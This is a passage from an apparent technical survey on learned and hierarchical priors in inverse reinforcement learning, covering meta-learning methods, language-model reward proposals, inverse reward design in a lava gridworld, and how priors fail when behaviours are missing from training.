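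Empirical Bayes is a simpler approach that picks a single prior, for example the one that makes the training demonstrations most probable. This is risky when there are few tasks. If three training agents all want coins, the best-fitting prior gives coins a probability of 1 and blue doors a probability of zero, whereas the hierarchical calculation gives coins a probability of only 4/5.

The integrals rarely have a closed form, so Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf approximate them by sampling. Their simplest method draws many guesses, each with a candidate prior, a reward for every task and a value for each agent's reliability. It weights each guess by the joint probability it gives the demonstrations. This wastes most of the guesses, because a useful guess has to fit every task. If one reward in ten fits a given task well, only one guess in $10^{20}$ fits 20 tasks. They therefore also use Metropolis–Hastings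 sampling, which builds a chain of guesses that tends to move towards those with higher posterior probability.

They find the Boltzmann model hard to justify and offer another model that does without it. Here the learner first infers a distribution over the agent's policies. For each policy, it supposes that the agent loses less than some amount $\varepsilon$ by following it, and spreads weight over all the rewards for which this is true. A prior on $\varepsilon$ expresses how competent the agents are likely to be. If there are finitely many candidate rewards, with values between 0 and 1, then averaging over $K$ sampled policies leaves an expected error in the estimated values of at most

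$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{K}}\left(2+\tfrac12\sqrt{\ln K}\right).$$

With a discount factor of 0.95 and 10,000 samples, the bound is 0.70, while the largest possible return is 20. The bound covers only sampling error. The model also has the same problem as exact optimality, because a constant reward meets the condition for every policy and every $\varepsilon$. If the learner spreads the weight evenly, no other candidate can end up with more weight than the constant reward, however purposeful the behaviour.

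In one experiment, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf divided ten demonstrations among one, two, five or ten tasks. The hierarchical model's advantage over a learner that imitated the demonstrator grew with the number of tasks. Part of this growth may have come from the imitator doing worse, since the same ten demonstrations had to cover more goals. In another experiment, they used one noisy 50-step demonstration from each of 20 random tasks. The hierarchical model lost clearly less return than a flat model that assumed one reward for all the tasks. Its advantage grew with more tasks, while the flat model slowly got worse.

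This shows that pooling agents with different goals hurts performance, but it is weaker evidence about learned priors. The true rewards came from the same kind of hierarchy that the learner assumed. The experiments also measured the loss on the tasks that had supplied the demonstrations, where the hierarchy improves each estimate by using information from the other tasks. They did not test the prior on a new task.

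### A starting point that acts as a prior

A neural network that computes rewards from images has so many weights that a full prior distribution over them would be hard to handle. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, store the experience from earlier tasks in a single set of starting weights $\theta$. Their method, MandRIL, is a form of meta-learning, in which a program uses many tasks to become better at learning the next one. It searches for a $\theta$ from which a few demonstrations of a new task lead quickly to a good reward.

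Training repeats four steps:

1. Choose a batch of training tasks and divide the demonstrations of each into an adaptation set and a withheld set.
2. For each task, start from $\theta$ and compute the loss $L^{\text{tr}}$, the negative log-probability of the adaptation set under the maximum entropy model. Take one step down its gradient to obtain $\phi = \theta - \alpha\nabla L^{\text{tr}}(\theta)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.
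3. Compute the same kind of loss for $\phi$ on the withheld set.
4. Change $\theta$ to reduce the total withheld loss over the batch.

The inner step compares how often the agent would be expected to visit each state under the current reward with how often it does so in the demonstrations. If the expected number of steps on grass is three and the demonstrations contain one, the inner step lowers the reward for grass. The outer step needs more computation. Changing $\theta$ changes the withheld loss through $\phi$, so the program must calculate how a small change in $\theta$ would affect the predicted policy and therefore the inner step. It has to solve the planning problem repeatedly, which requires a known transition function and a manageable number of states.

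On a new task, the learner starts from the final $\theta$ and takes only inner steps. Because it takes few of them, it cannot move far from $\theta$, much as a learner with a narrow prior cannot move far from the prior mean. The correspondence is exact when the loss is quadratic. Suppose the reward has one weight $w$ and the loss is $\frac{h}{2}(w-\hat w)^2$, where $\hat w$ fits the demonstrations best and $h$ measures how sharply the fit worsens away from it. After $k$ steps, the weight is

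$$w_k = (1-\alpha h)^k\,\theta + \big(1-(1-\alpha h)^k\big)\,\hat w.$$

The MAP estimate under a Gaussian prior with mean $\theta$ and variance $\sigma^2$ is also a weighted average of $\theta$ and $\hat w$, with weight $1/(1+h\sigma^2)$ on $\theta$. The two agree if

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{(1-\alpha h)^{-k}-1}{h}.$$

With $h=1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, one step corresponds to a prior variance of 0.11 and 20 steps to a prior variance of 7.2. Xu and colleagues found that even a model trained with one inner step kept improving on new tasks as it took more steps, up to 20. Under the quadratic approximation, they used a much wider prior than the one for which they had optimised the starting point.

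Real demonstrations do not give a quadratic loss. Xu and colleagues describe the Gaussian interpretation as a coarse approximation for deep networks and say that the adapted weights are unlikely to be a posterior mode. The starting point still influences the result like a prior, especially where the demonstrations are uninformative. In the coin example, the likelihood depends only on the sum of the two weights, so every inner step changes both weights by the same amount. A learner that starts from (1, 0) therefore arrives at (1.5, 0.5) and goes to the red door for the coin. If all the training tasks had taken place in the training house, the outer steps would also have changed both weights equally, and the difference between the weights would still be the one set by their random initial values.

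Xu and colleagues first tested MandRIL in small two-dimensional worlds drawn from a video game. Each task drew on a hundred game objects, using one as the goal and two as obstacles, and the agent also preferred some kinds of ground. The learner saw demonstrations in one world and had to act in another with the same objects rearranged. With fewer than ten demonstrations, MandRIL lost much less return than a network trained from random weights, which caught up at about 20 demonstrations. The advantage also held for objects that had not appeared in training.

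The harder test used simulated houses. In navigation tasks the agent had to reach an object or a place, and in pick-and-place tasks it had to fetch an object and take it elsewhere. The reward network received panoramic first-person images with each kind of object already labelled. There were 1,004 training tasks, 236 test tasks in the same houses and 173 in new houses. The learner received five demonstrations of each test task. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the best policy for the inferred reward succeeded, averaged over three runs.

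| Method | Pick-and-place, familiar houses | Navigation, familiar houses | Pick-and-place, new houses | Navigation, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrated actions | 0.4 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 |
| Ordinary pre-training, then adaptation | 37.3 | 83.7 | 38.3 | 89.7 |
| Learning each reward from scratch | 42.4 | 87.9 | 48.1 | 89.9 |
| MandRIL | 52.3 | 90.7 | 56.3 | 91.0 |
| MandRIL before adaptation | 6.0 | 35.3 | 4.3 | 34.6 |

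Ordinary pre-training follows the average gradient over all the training tasks, towards a reward that suits them all reasonably well. It did worse than learning from scratch in every column, which is negative transfer. MandRIL used the same training tasks and did better than learning from scratch, so the tasks were useful and the difference came from how each method stored what it learned. The last row shows that MandRIL's starting reward was almost useless for pick-and-place until the learner adapted it.

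The gain in new houses is less certain than it looks from the percentages. Judging from the other methods' overall success rates, about 55 of the 173 tasks were pick-and-place, so the improvement from 48.1% to 56.3% amounts to four or five tasks per run. On navigation the gain was only about one percentage point. Learning from scratch was a strong baseline because the program could use every image from the house, over 2,000 on average, and not only those along the demonstrated routes.

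### Inferring a hidden context from one demonstration

MandRIL requires training demonstrations to be grouped by task. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) dropped this requirement in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*. They assume that each demonstration has a hidden context $m$, such as the position of the goal, and train three networks together. An inference network $q(m\mid\tau)$ estimates the context from a demonstration $\tau$, a reward network $f(s,a,m)$ computes rewards for that context, and a policy network learns from them. Training follows the adversarial method of Fu and colleagues, with the context as an extra input.

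On its own, this would allow the reward network to ignore $m$ and learn one average reward for all the tasks. Yu and colleagues therefore add a term that training tries to make as large as possible:

$$L_{\text{info}} = \mathbb{E}_{m}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p(\tau\mid m)}\big[\log q(m\mid\tau)\big],$$

where $p(\tau\mid m)$ is the behaviour that the reward for context $m$ produces. The term is large if the inference network can recover the context from that behaviour. With two equally common contexts, a reward that ignores $m$ leaves the network guessing, and the term is $\log 0.5$, or −0.69. If each context leads to clearly different behaviour, the term is close to 0.

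The learner does not know how common each context is, so to sample contexts for training, it picks a training demonstration at random and samples a context from $q$. If most of the demonstrators wanted coins, most of the sampled contexts will represent coins. The training set therefore determines the prior, which can have as many peaks as there are kinds of task.

For a new task, the learner samples a context from $q$ given the single demonstration and keeps that context. This works poorly when the demonstration is ambiguous. Suppose 90% of agents want coins, $q$ is accurate, and the demonstration comes from the training house. The learner acts on the coin hypothesis 90% of the time and the door hypothesis 10% of the time, regardless of what the agent wants. In the held-out house, it therefore picks the wrong room with probability 0.18, for an average loss of 0.36. Planning with the posterior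 mean reward would always lead to the coin, for an average loss of 0.20.

Yu and colleagues made Fu and colleagues' maze and robot tests harder by also varying the goal. In the maze, the learner received one demonstration of a new goal before the barrier moved. A new policy trained on the inferred reward scored −9.04, fairly close to the expert's −5.37. The policy learned alongside the reward still headed for the old gap and scored −28.93. Without the context variable, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning produced a reward averaged over the goals, and a policy trained on it scored −29.07.

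For the four-legged robot with two disabled legs, the inferred reward led to a score of 152.62, compared with −46.77 for the original policy and 331.17 for the expert. This is better evidence of generalisation to a changed body than to new goals, because the robot only had to walk forwards or backwards and the demonstration showed which. In the maze, the jointly trained policy and imitation methods with a context variable did about equally well before the barrier was moved, so inferring a reward helped there only after the move.

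### When the learner can see the context

Sometimes the context is visible. A clinician knows a patient's age and weight before treatment starts, and the right trade-off between the benefits and risks of a drug may depend on them. Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, learn a mapping from contexts to rewards, so that the learner can act for a new patient without any demonstration. In the case they analyse mathematically, the reward in context $c$ is

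$$R_c(s) = c^{\top} W\,\phi(s),$$

where $\phi(s)$ lists the features of the state and $W$ is a matrix that the learner has to find. The entries of $c$ are non-negative and sum to one, so the reward for each context is a blend of a few basic rewards. The transition probabilities blend in the same way.

The learner looks for the $W$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\max_\pi\, c^{\top}W\big(\mu_c^{\pi}-\mu_c^{E}\big)\Big],$$

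where $\mu_c^{\pi}$ is the expected discounted sum of the features under policy $\pi$, and $\mu_c^{E}$ is the same sum for the expert. The quantity in brackets is the return that the expert appears to lose if $W$ is correct. It is never negative, and it is zero in every context if the expert is optimal for the inferred rewards. Belogolovsky and colleagues prove that this loss is convex in $W$, so the learner can minimise it by repeated small steps, even with a single demonstration per context. Setting $W$ to zero would also give a loss of zero, but their algorithms avoid this by rescaling $W$ to length 1 after each step or by requiring non-negative entries that sum to one.

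The learned mapping acts as a different prior for each context, with all its probability on one reward function. This is efficient if the mapping has the right form. Suppose avoiding low blood pressure has a weight of 1 for the youngest patients and 3 for the oldest. The linear mapping gives a weight of 2 at the age halfway between them. If the true weight stays at 1 until a certain age and then jumps to 3, the mapping is wrong for many patients, and the learner has no demonstration from a new patient to correct it before acting. Neural networks can represent such jumps, but the convexity result no longer applies.

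Belogolovsky and colleagues also adapt the ellipsoid method of Amin and colleagues to cases where an expert steps in after a mistake. If the context has $d$ entries and there are $k$ features, the number of times the learner loses more than $\epsilon$ grows no faster than $d^2k^2\log\big(dk/((1-\gamma)\epsilon)\big)$, even if an adversary chooses the contexts. They report that their methods generalised to unseen contexts in a model of sepsis treatment built from patient records, and did better than copying the physicians' actions.

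### Learning from behaviour with known rewards

The methods so far have to assume how rewards produce behaviour, whereas Schwarzer and colleagues rely on tasks with known rewards instead. For each task they supply recorded behaviour $T$ and the true reward at a number of states, which need not be states that the agent visited. A network receives the behaviour and a state $s$ and predicts the reward there. Training minimises the squared error, and for any prediction $g$ the expected error given the behaviour is

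$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g-R(s))^2\mid T\big] = \operatorname{Var}\big(R(s)\mid T\big) + \big(g-\mathbb{E}[R(s)\mid T]\big)^2.$$

The network cannot reduce the first term, so its best prediction is $\mathbb{E}[R(s)\mid T]$, the posterior mean reward. The frequency of each reward in the training set supplies the prior for this posterior, and the behaviour recorded with each reward supplies the likelihood, without anyone specifying either.

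Suppose 90% of the training agents wanted coins, with weights (2, 0), and 10% wanted blue doors, with weights (0, 2). Given a new agent's demonstration in the training house, an ideal network would infer weights of (1.8, 0.2). Given a second demonstration, in which the agent chose a coin behind a red door over an empty room behind a blue door, it would infer about (1.97, 0.03). Bayes' formula gives the same answers with the right prior and the Boltzmann model, but the network learns them from examples.

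Schwarzer and colleagues prove that the method approaches the best possible result as the training set grows, under six assumptions:

- The sets of states and actions are compact (for sets of numbers, closed and bounded), and returns are bounded.
- The reward function is random and continuous.
- The set of possible network weights is compact.
- The possible networks are equicontinuous, which means that one common limit applies to how much a small change of input can change their outputs.
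- Training finds the lowest possible squared error, and one of the possible networks computes a continuous version of the posterior mean.
- The behaviour and rewards come from the true distribution, and the labelled states from a distribution that covers the whole state space.

The inferred reward then converges to the posterior mean, uniformly over all states and all behaviour in the support of the training distribution. Planning with the posterior mean maximises expected return, and small errors in the reward cause only small errors in return, so the returns of the learner's policies converge to this maximum. The theorem therefore guarantees the best average return given the available behaviour, but that return may still be poor if the behaviour is ambiguous.

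The theorem depends most on the assumption about the true distribution, which requires the training set to already contain the right prior and behaviour model. Researchers can rarely verify that training found the lowest possible error. The theorem also does not cover one of the team's own tests, because its reward is discontinuous, jumping when the robot succeeds.

That test came from Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. The arm had to either reach a point or pick up an object and place it at a goal, and the goals varied at random. Unless stated otherwise, the network trained on 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states with known rewards. A new policy then trained on the inferred reward. It scored 1 if it ended at the goal and 0 if it ended no closer than it started.

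In one version of pick-and-place, the demonstrator gestured towards the goal without touching the object. Policies trained on the inferred reward scored 0.822, compared with 0.903 for policies trained on the true reward. Three imitation methods, each given only the new task's demonstrations, scored 0 or less. The gestures don't show how to grasp an object, so the network must have learned that part of the reward from the training tasks. It needed the gesture only to locate the goal.

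The method also worked well with demonstrators that made large but consistent errors, as long as the goal could still be inferred from their behaviour. One kind of demonstrator reached for a point systematically displaced from its goal. In the most extreme case, this point was the goal's mirror image. The training agents made the same kind of error, as the method requires.

The amount of training data had a large effect. In the following results, the demonstrator circled around the wrong position.

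| Training tasks | Reaching, 100 labelled states per task | Reaching, 10,000 labelled states per task | Pick-and-place, 100 labelled states per task | Pick-and-place, 10,000 labelled states per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 320 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| 80 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

With 10,000 labelled states per task, the pick-and-place score fell from 0.78 to 0.50 as the number of tasks fell from 1,280 to 80. Having fewer labelled states in total could explain part of this fall. In the reaching tasks, however, 1,280 tasks with 100 labels each led to a higher score than 80 tasks with 10,000 labels each, despite having less than a sixth as many labels in total. A varied set of tasks evidently helped more than many labels on a few tasks, as one would expect if the tasks serve as the prior. As in McKinney and colleagues' experiments, the main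 failures came from misplaced rewards in states that the data did not cover.

Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use behaviour with known rewards for the likelihood alone and keep an explicit prior. Given training examples $(s_j,a_j,R_j)$, they estimate the probability of a state and action under a candidate reward $R$ by

$$\hat p(s,a\mid R)=\frac{\sum_j K\big(d_s((s,a),(s_j,a_j))/h\big)\,K'\big(d_r(R,R_j)/h'\big)}{\sum_l K'\big(d_r(R,R_l)/h'\big)}.$$

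Here $d_s$ measures the distance between two pairs of states and actions, $d_r$ the distance between two rewards, and the kernels $K$ and $K'$ give less weight to more distant examples. The widths $h$ and $h'$ control how quickly that weight falls. The formula thus bases its estimate on what agents with similar rewards did. The program multiplies these estimates over the new agent's actions and then by the prior, as in Bayes' formula. It never has to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward, the step that takes most of the time in Ramachandran and Amir's method.

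Keeping the prior separate helps when the population changes. If the share of agents that want coins falls from 90% to 60%, the programmer can change one number in the prior. The predictions of Schwarzer and colleagues' network already reflect the old share, so the network would need new or reweighted training data. Even with an explicit prior, the estimates depend on the training set. If no training reward is close to a candidate reward, Gaussian kernels give nearly all the weight to the nearest training reward, so the estimated behaviour is that of an agent that wanted something else.

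### Rewards proposed by language models

Language models have learned from text about what people want and how programmers write reward functions. Several methods from 2025 use this knowledge in place of a set of training tasks. In each of the three described here, the language model affects which rewards the learner considers, though none of them defines an explicit prior density.

*PROF* (2025) comes closest to drawing from a prior. Its language model receives a description of the environment and writes several candidate reward functions as Python programs, relying only on general knowledge about the task. The method then ranks the candidates, without assigning them probabilities, and repeatedly revises the best one. It is designed for offline imitation, in which the learner has only recorded data and cannot try out actions.

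*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) starts from the expert's trajectories. A language model proposes reward programs, and an evolutionary search keeps and alters the better ones. Sapora and colleagues report accurate rewards and strong policies for simulated robots, gridworlds with instructions, and tasks on an Android phone. A person can read the resulting program to check whether it gives reward for the coin or for the blue door, which is much harder with a neural network's weights. However, reading the program does not show which of the two the agent wanted.

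*Masked IRL* (2025) combines demonstrations with a short instruction from the demonstrator. In its example, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table near a person and a laptop, and the instruction contains an ambiguous phrase such as "stay away". A language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to work out what the phrase refers to. If the arm made a detour around the laptop, the phrase probably refers to the laptop. The model then predicts which parts of the state matter for the reward. This can resolve an ambiguity that demonstrations alone cannot. In the training house, a learner given the instruction "get the coin" would know to ignore the colour of the door. But if the learner leaves out a relevant feature by mistake, it cannot later learn that the feature matters, because the prior now gives zero probability to rewards that depend on it.

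A language model would probably rank collecting coins above visiting blue doors as a goal, since people often write about wanting money. That ranking is useful evidence about what a human agent wants, but it would be misleading for a robot built to inspect blue doors, and demonstrations from the training house would not reveal the error.

It is also hard to know whether a task is new to a language model. Reward code for popular simulated robots is public, so the answer may be in the model's training data. Researchers could test for this by replacing names such as "coin" with arbitrary labels and changing the true reward. If the inferred rewards get much worse with the labels alone, much of the prior came from the names. If they get worse only when the true reward changes, the model was probably reproducing a memorised answer.

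## What happens when a behaviour is left out of training

A prior learned only from unhurried drivers can mislead the learner about a driver in a hurry, and the problem is worse when the prior gives less weight to her reward. A different problem arises if the demonstrations come from situations in which she could not show what she wants.

### The prior gives the true reward no weight

Let $x$ be the reward for overtaking a lorry minus the reward for staying behind it. Every driver in training had an $x$ between −3 and −1, and the learned prior is zero outside that range. A new driver has $x = 2$ and follows the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, so she overtakes 88% of the time.

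Her true reward is outside the support, so it can never gain weight. As demonstrations accumulate, the posterior instead concentrates on the reward in the support that comes closest to predicting her behaviour. This is the reward $R$ with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_R(a\mid s)},$$

averaged over the states in the demonstrations. Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\pi_R$ is the policy that $R$ predicts. The divergence is the average log-likelihood per choice that $R$ loses compared with the true reward, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It is 2.33 nats for $x = -3$ and 0.83 nats for $x = -1$. The posterior therefore settles on −1, which implies that she would overtake only 27% of the time. If the learner drives for her, it stays behind every lorry and loses 2 each time. More demonstrations only make it more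 certain.

The closest reward in the prior's support can fit the demonstrations perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose a driver overtakes because she is in a hurry, and the support includes rewards for being in the outside lane. A suitable reward of this kind explains her overtaking exactly, but on an empty motorway it would keep the learner in the outside lane, where a hurried driver has no reason to be.

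Learners that use neural networks seldom have an explicit support, but they have a similar limit. If a new agent's behaviour was missing from the training set, the guarantee proved by Schwarzer and colleagues no longer holds, and the inferred reward depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

### The prior gives it a little weight

Any weight above zero allows the learner to recover eventually, provided the demonstrations distinguish the true reward from its rivals. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. The true reward predicts that it will take the better one with probability 0.8, and a rival reward predicts 0.5. On average, each choice moves the log of the odds towards the true reward by

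$$0.8\,\log\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2\,\log\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.193 \text{ nats}.$$

If the prior gives the true reward a weight of one in a thousand, the true reward starts 6.9 nats behind and takes about 36 choices to reach even odds. With a weight of one in a million, it takes about 72. Individual runs vary a lot around these averages. After 36 choices, roughly a third of runs will have odds more extreme than 28 to 1 for or against the true reward.

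The number of choices needed for recovery grows only with the logarithm of the starting odds, so the similarity of the rival's predictions often matters more than the prior weight. If the rival predicts 0.7 instead of 0.5, each choice provides only 0.026 nats of evidence, and recovery from starting odds of one in a thousand takes about 270 choices. Weakening the likelihood, as Topper and colleagues did, slows recovery in proportion.

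More training tasks can make the problem worse, because a hierarchical learner treats the experimenter's omission of one kind of agent as evidence that the kind is rare. The learner from the previous section allows two kinds of agent, with a uniform hyperprior over their shares. After seeing 10 agents, all of the first kind, it assigns a probability of 1/12 to the next agent being of the second kind. After 100 agents of the first kind the probability is 1/102, and after 1,000 it is 1/1,002. With the same 0.193 nats per choice, recovery takes about 12, 24 and 36 choices.

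### A feature never varies in training

Demonstrations carry information about a feature only if the agent's choices affect how much of it the agent gets. If a feature has the same value whatever the agent does, its weight cancels out of the likelihood. The posterior for that weight then equals the prior, unless the prior links it to other weights that the demonstrations reveal.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for avoiding accidents when a reward function omits something the robot later encounters. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects grass and dirt, tests the robot on those, and rewards it for arriving quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot later encounters lava. Alice's reward has no penalty for lava because she never thought of it, so a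 robot that follows the reward literally may drive through it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants, much as inverse reinforcement learning treats a demonstration. They call the reward she wrote the proxy, with weights $\tilde w$, and assume that designers tend to write proxies that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the expected amount of each feature that the robot collects there when it follows the proxy. If the true weights are $w$, the probability of the proxy is proportional to $\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi)$, where $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. The posterior is

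$$P(w\mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w),$$

where $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over all the proxies she could have written. No proxy could lead the robot to lava in an environment without any, so the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero for all of them. The lava weight therefore disappears from both the numerator and $\tilde Z(w)$, and its posterior is its prior. Alice's omission of a penalty does not count as evidence that lava is harmless.

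Computing $\tilde Z(w)$ exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible proxy. One approximation uses a random sample of proxies. Another computes how the robot behaves under Alice's proxy in the training environment, treats that behaviour as $\beta$ expert demonstrations, and applies maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. $\beta$ is larger when Alice is better at designing rewards.

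### Acting on the uncertainty

A correct posterior does not protect the robot if it plans with the average reward. Suppose three rewards sampled from the posterior give a lava cell weights of 1.5, 0 and −1.5, and that crossing one lava cell saves 0.6 compared with going around. The average lava weight is 0, so the robot crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead choose the trajectory $\xi$ that does best when each state has its worst sampled reward:

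$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \sum_{s\in\xi} \min_i\, w_i^{\top}\phi(s).$$

Crossing is now worth 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.9, so the robot goes around.

Taking the minimum over reward samples once for the whole trajectory was less reliable than taking it in each state. Suppose lava and ice are both unfamiliar terrains, and one sample gives lava −1.5 and ice 1.5 while another reverses these values. A path with one cell of each is worth 0 under both samples, so it looks safe. Taking the minimum in each state gives −1.5 for each cell, or −3 in total.

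Worst-case planning needs a reference point because adding a constant to a feature everywhere can change the worst case, even though it leaves the posterior unchanged. For example, if a programmer shifts the features so that they are all zero for one action, that action is worth exactly 0 under every sampled reward function. The robot then takes it unless the alternative is better under every sample. Of the reference points compared, average feature values from the training environment worked best. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim of such planning as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the sampled reward functions.

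The amount of caution also depends on how many samples the robot draws, even though that number has nothing to do with lava. If the prior on lava's weight is a standard Gaussian, the lowest of 10 samples is about −1.5 on average and the lowest of 1,000 is about −3.2. A robot that draws more samples will therefore accept a longer detour to avoid lava.

The experiments took place in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the cells in the test maps were lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. In another, two sensors agreed about every terrain in training, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target, so training gave no evidence about which sensor's reading mattered. In both versions, the robot with inverse reward design entered lava less often than one that followed the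 proxy reward literally.

Two harder versions had no lava feature. Each terrain produced a different distribution over 50 raw measurements, and Alice's proxy came either from a linear fit to those measurements or from a classifier whose only labels were target, dirt and grass. Inverse reward design helped about as much with the linear fit as it had in the simpler versions. Both robots did worse with the classifier, which sometimes labelled lava as the target.

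These results are weaker evidence than they seem. The team scored the robots by how often they touched lava, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score. Lava was always bad, so caution about new terrain was always right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one. They had also chosen their planning method after preliminary trials on the two simpler versions. The approach also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. If the robot described terrain only by its colour values, for instance, probably no linear reward would represent Alice's wishes well.

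### A learned prior shrinks what it has not seen

If the weight of a feature can take any value, leaving out agents with large weights makes the learned prior too narrow. The learner then underestimates such weights even when the demonstrations are informative. Suppose each demonstration gives a noisy reading of the weight, with noise variance 1, and the learned prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $v$. After $n$ demonstrations the estimate is, on average,

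$$\hat w = \frac{n v}{n v + 1}\; w_{\text{true}}.$$

With 10 demonstrations, the estimated weight is 91% of the true weight if the prior variance is 1, but only 9% if it is 0.01. Under the narrower prior, a driver whose true weight for saving time is 2 would appear to have a weight of 0.18. Reaching 90% of the true weight would take 900 demonstrations under that prior, compared with 9 under the wider one.

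The learner is also overconfident. With a prior variance of 0.01, the posterior after 10 demonstrations has a standard deviation of about 0.095, so the true weight is 19 standard deviations from the estimate. Worst-case planning does not help because all the sampled rewards will be close to 0.18. A robot can be cautious about lava only if its prior on the lava weight is wide. If it learned that prior from tasks where almost nothing unusual mattered, it would treat new terrain as safe.

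### Experiments that leave something out

MandRIL, which learns starting weights for a reward network, kept its advantage when Xu and colleagues trained it on 1,000 tasks and then tested it with five game objects that had not appeared in training. Only the objects' appearance was new. Every agent still went to one object, avoided the other two and preferred dirt to grass, with the same reward values as in training. The results therefore show that the learned starting point helps the network connect familiar goals with unfamiliar images, but not how it would cope with a new kind of behaviour, such as visiting two objects in order. Even the evidence about appearance is limited, because there were only 32 test tasks and five objects form only ten different sets of three.

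Frans, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, left whole families of rewards out of training. Their agent has to act on a new reward function without further training, given 32 states labelled with their rewards. An encoder network compresses these into a short vector that specifies the policy's task. The agent does not infer rewards from demonstrations, so the experiment tests the training distribution of rewards, not inference from behaviour.

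Frans and colleagues did not know which rewards the agent would face, so they trained it on a mixture of three families of random reward functions. The first penalises the agent at every step until it reaches a randomly chosen state. The second is a linear function of the state, with most weights set to zero. The third is the output of a small neural network with random weights. They avoided completely random functions, which no encoder can compress.

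They then trained agents on every subset of the families. The test tasks required a simulated four-legged robot in a maze to reach places, move in a given direction, collect rewards scattered by a noise generator, or follow hand-designed paths. The maximum score is 100.

| Families used in training | Reaching places | Moving in a direction | Scattered rewards | Set paths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
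| All three | 48.8 | 55.2 | 21.3 | 63.8 | 47.3 |
| Without goal rewards | 8.0 | 47.9 | 14.8 | 58.5 | 32.3 |
| Without linear rewards | 52.0 | 5.1 | 19.7 | 58.6 | 33.8 |
| Without random networks | 54.0 | 67.1 | 10.7 | 55.8 | 46.9 |

Without goal rewards, the agent became much worse at reaching places, and without linear rewards it became much worse at moving in a given direction. Leaving out the random networks barely changed the average, although performance fell by half on the scattered rewards and improved on directional movement.

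The effect of leaving out a behaviour also depended on which rewards remained in training. An agent trained only on random networks scored 24.0 at reaching places, but one trained on random networks and linear rewards scored 8.0. The experiment does not show whether the failures came from the encoder, which may have encoded an unfamiliar reward poorly, or from the policy, which had not been trained to pursue it. Training a policy directly on the true reward, without the encoder, would help distinguish these causes.

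Frans and colleagues call their choice of reward families somewhat ad hoc. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) shows how to train directly for several broad priors, including priors over smooth and sparse rewards. According to the paper, using only dense Gaussian rewards tends to produce narrow features.

### A missing behaviour or too little training?

Frans and colleagues gave every agent the same training budget, so the collapse on tasks from the removed family cannot be due to less training overall. Removing one of the three families raised each remaining family's share of the training from a third to a half, which may explain why some other scores rose. Xu and colleagues had no equal-budget control for the unseen objects.

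Another useful test is to add more tasks of the kinds already in the training set. If the learner just had too few tasks, this should help with the excluded behaviour too. If it has instead learned a low prior probability for that behaviour, the extra tasks should make it slower to recognise the behaviour.

The way performance changes with more demonstrations also helps identify the cause of a failure. If the prior excludes the true reward, the loss may level off above zero. If the prior gives the true reward a small but positive probability, performance improves little at first and then fairly suddenly. With a narrow Gaussian prior, the estimated reward weight moves gradually towards the true one. If the cause is a feature that never varied, more demonstrations from the same environment don't help, but a few from an environment where the feature varies can make a large difference.

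### Broader priors and their price

One remedy is to give weight to more rewards. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) study how to do this when two sources conflict. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. Each reward conflicts with one of the sources, so multiplying the two likelihoods would give every reward a low value, and normalising the result could produce a meaningless distribution. At least one source must rest on a bad model of Alice, so they look for a broader distribution that allows for either source being wrong.

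Krasheninnikov and colleagues' main method, MIRD, simulates behaviour from both rewards, mixes it in random proportions, and applies inverse reinforcement learning to the mixture. Repeating this with different proportions gives a distribution over rewards. They prove that optimising any reward in this distribution earns at least as much true return as optimising the worse of the two original rewards. A variant, MIRD-IF, also allows each feature's weight to come from either source independently, which gives 1,024 combinations if the sources disagree on 10 features. MIRD-IF covers more possible rewards than MIRD but lacks its guarantee.

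In a cooking task, a robot can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast. One reward source gives cake a weight of 3, toast 0 and pasta 1, and the other gives cake 0, toast 3 and pasta 1. The planner tries not to destroy options that might prove valuable. With MIRD, making dough is sensible because both sources favour something made from it. MIRD-IF allows for the possibility that the person wants neither cake nor toast, since each has weight 0 in one source, so the robot should save the flour in case she wants pasta. Which behaviour is better depends on how much the designer trusts the sources.

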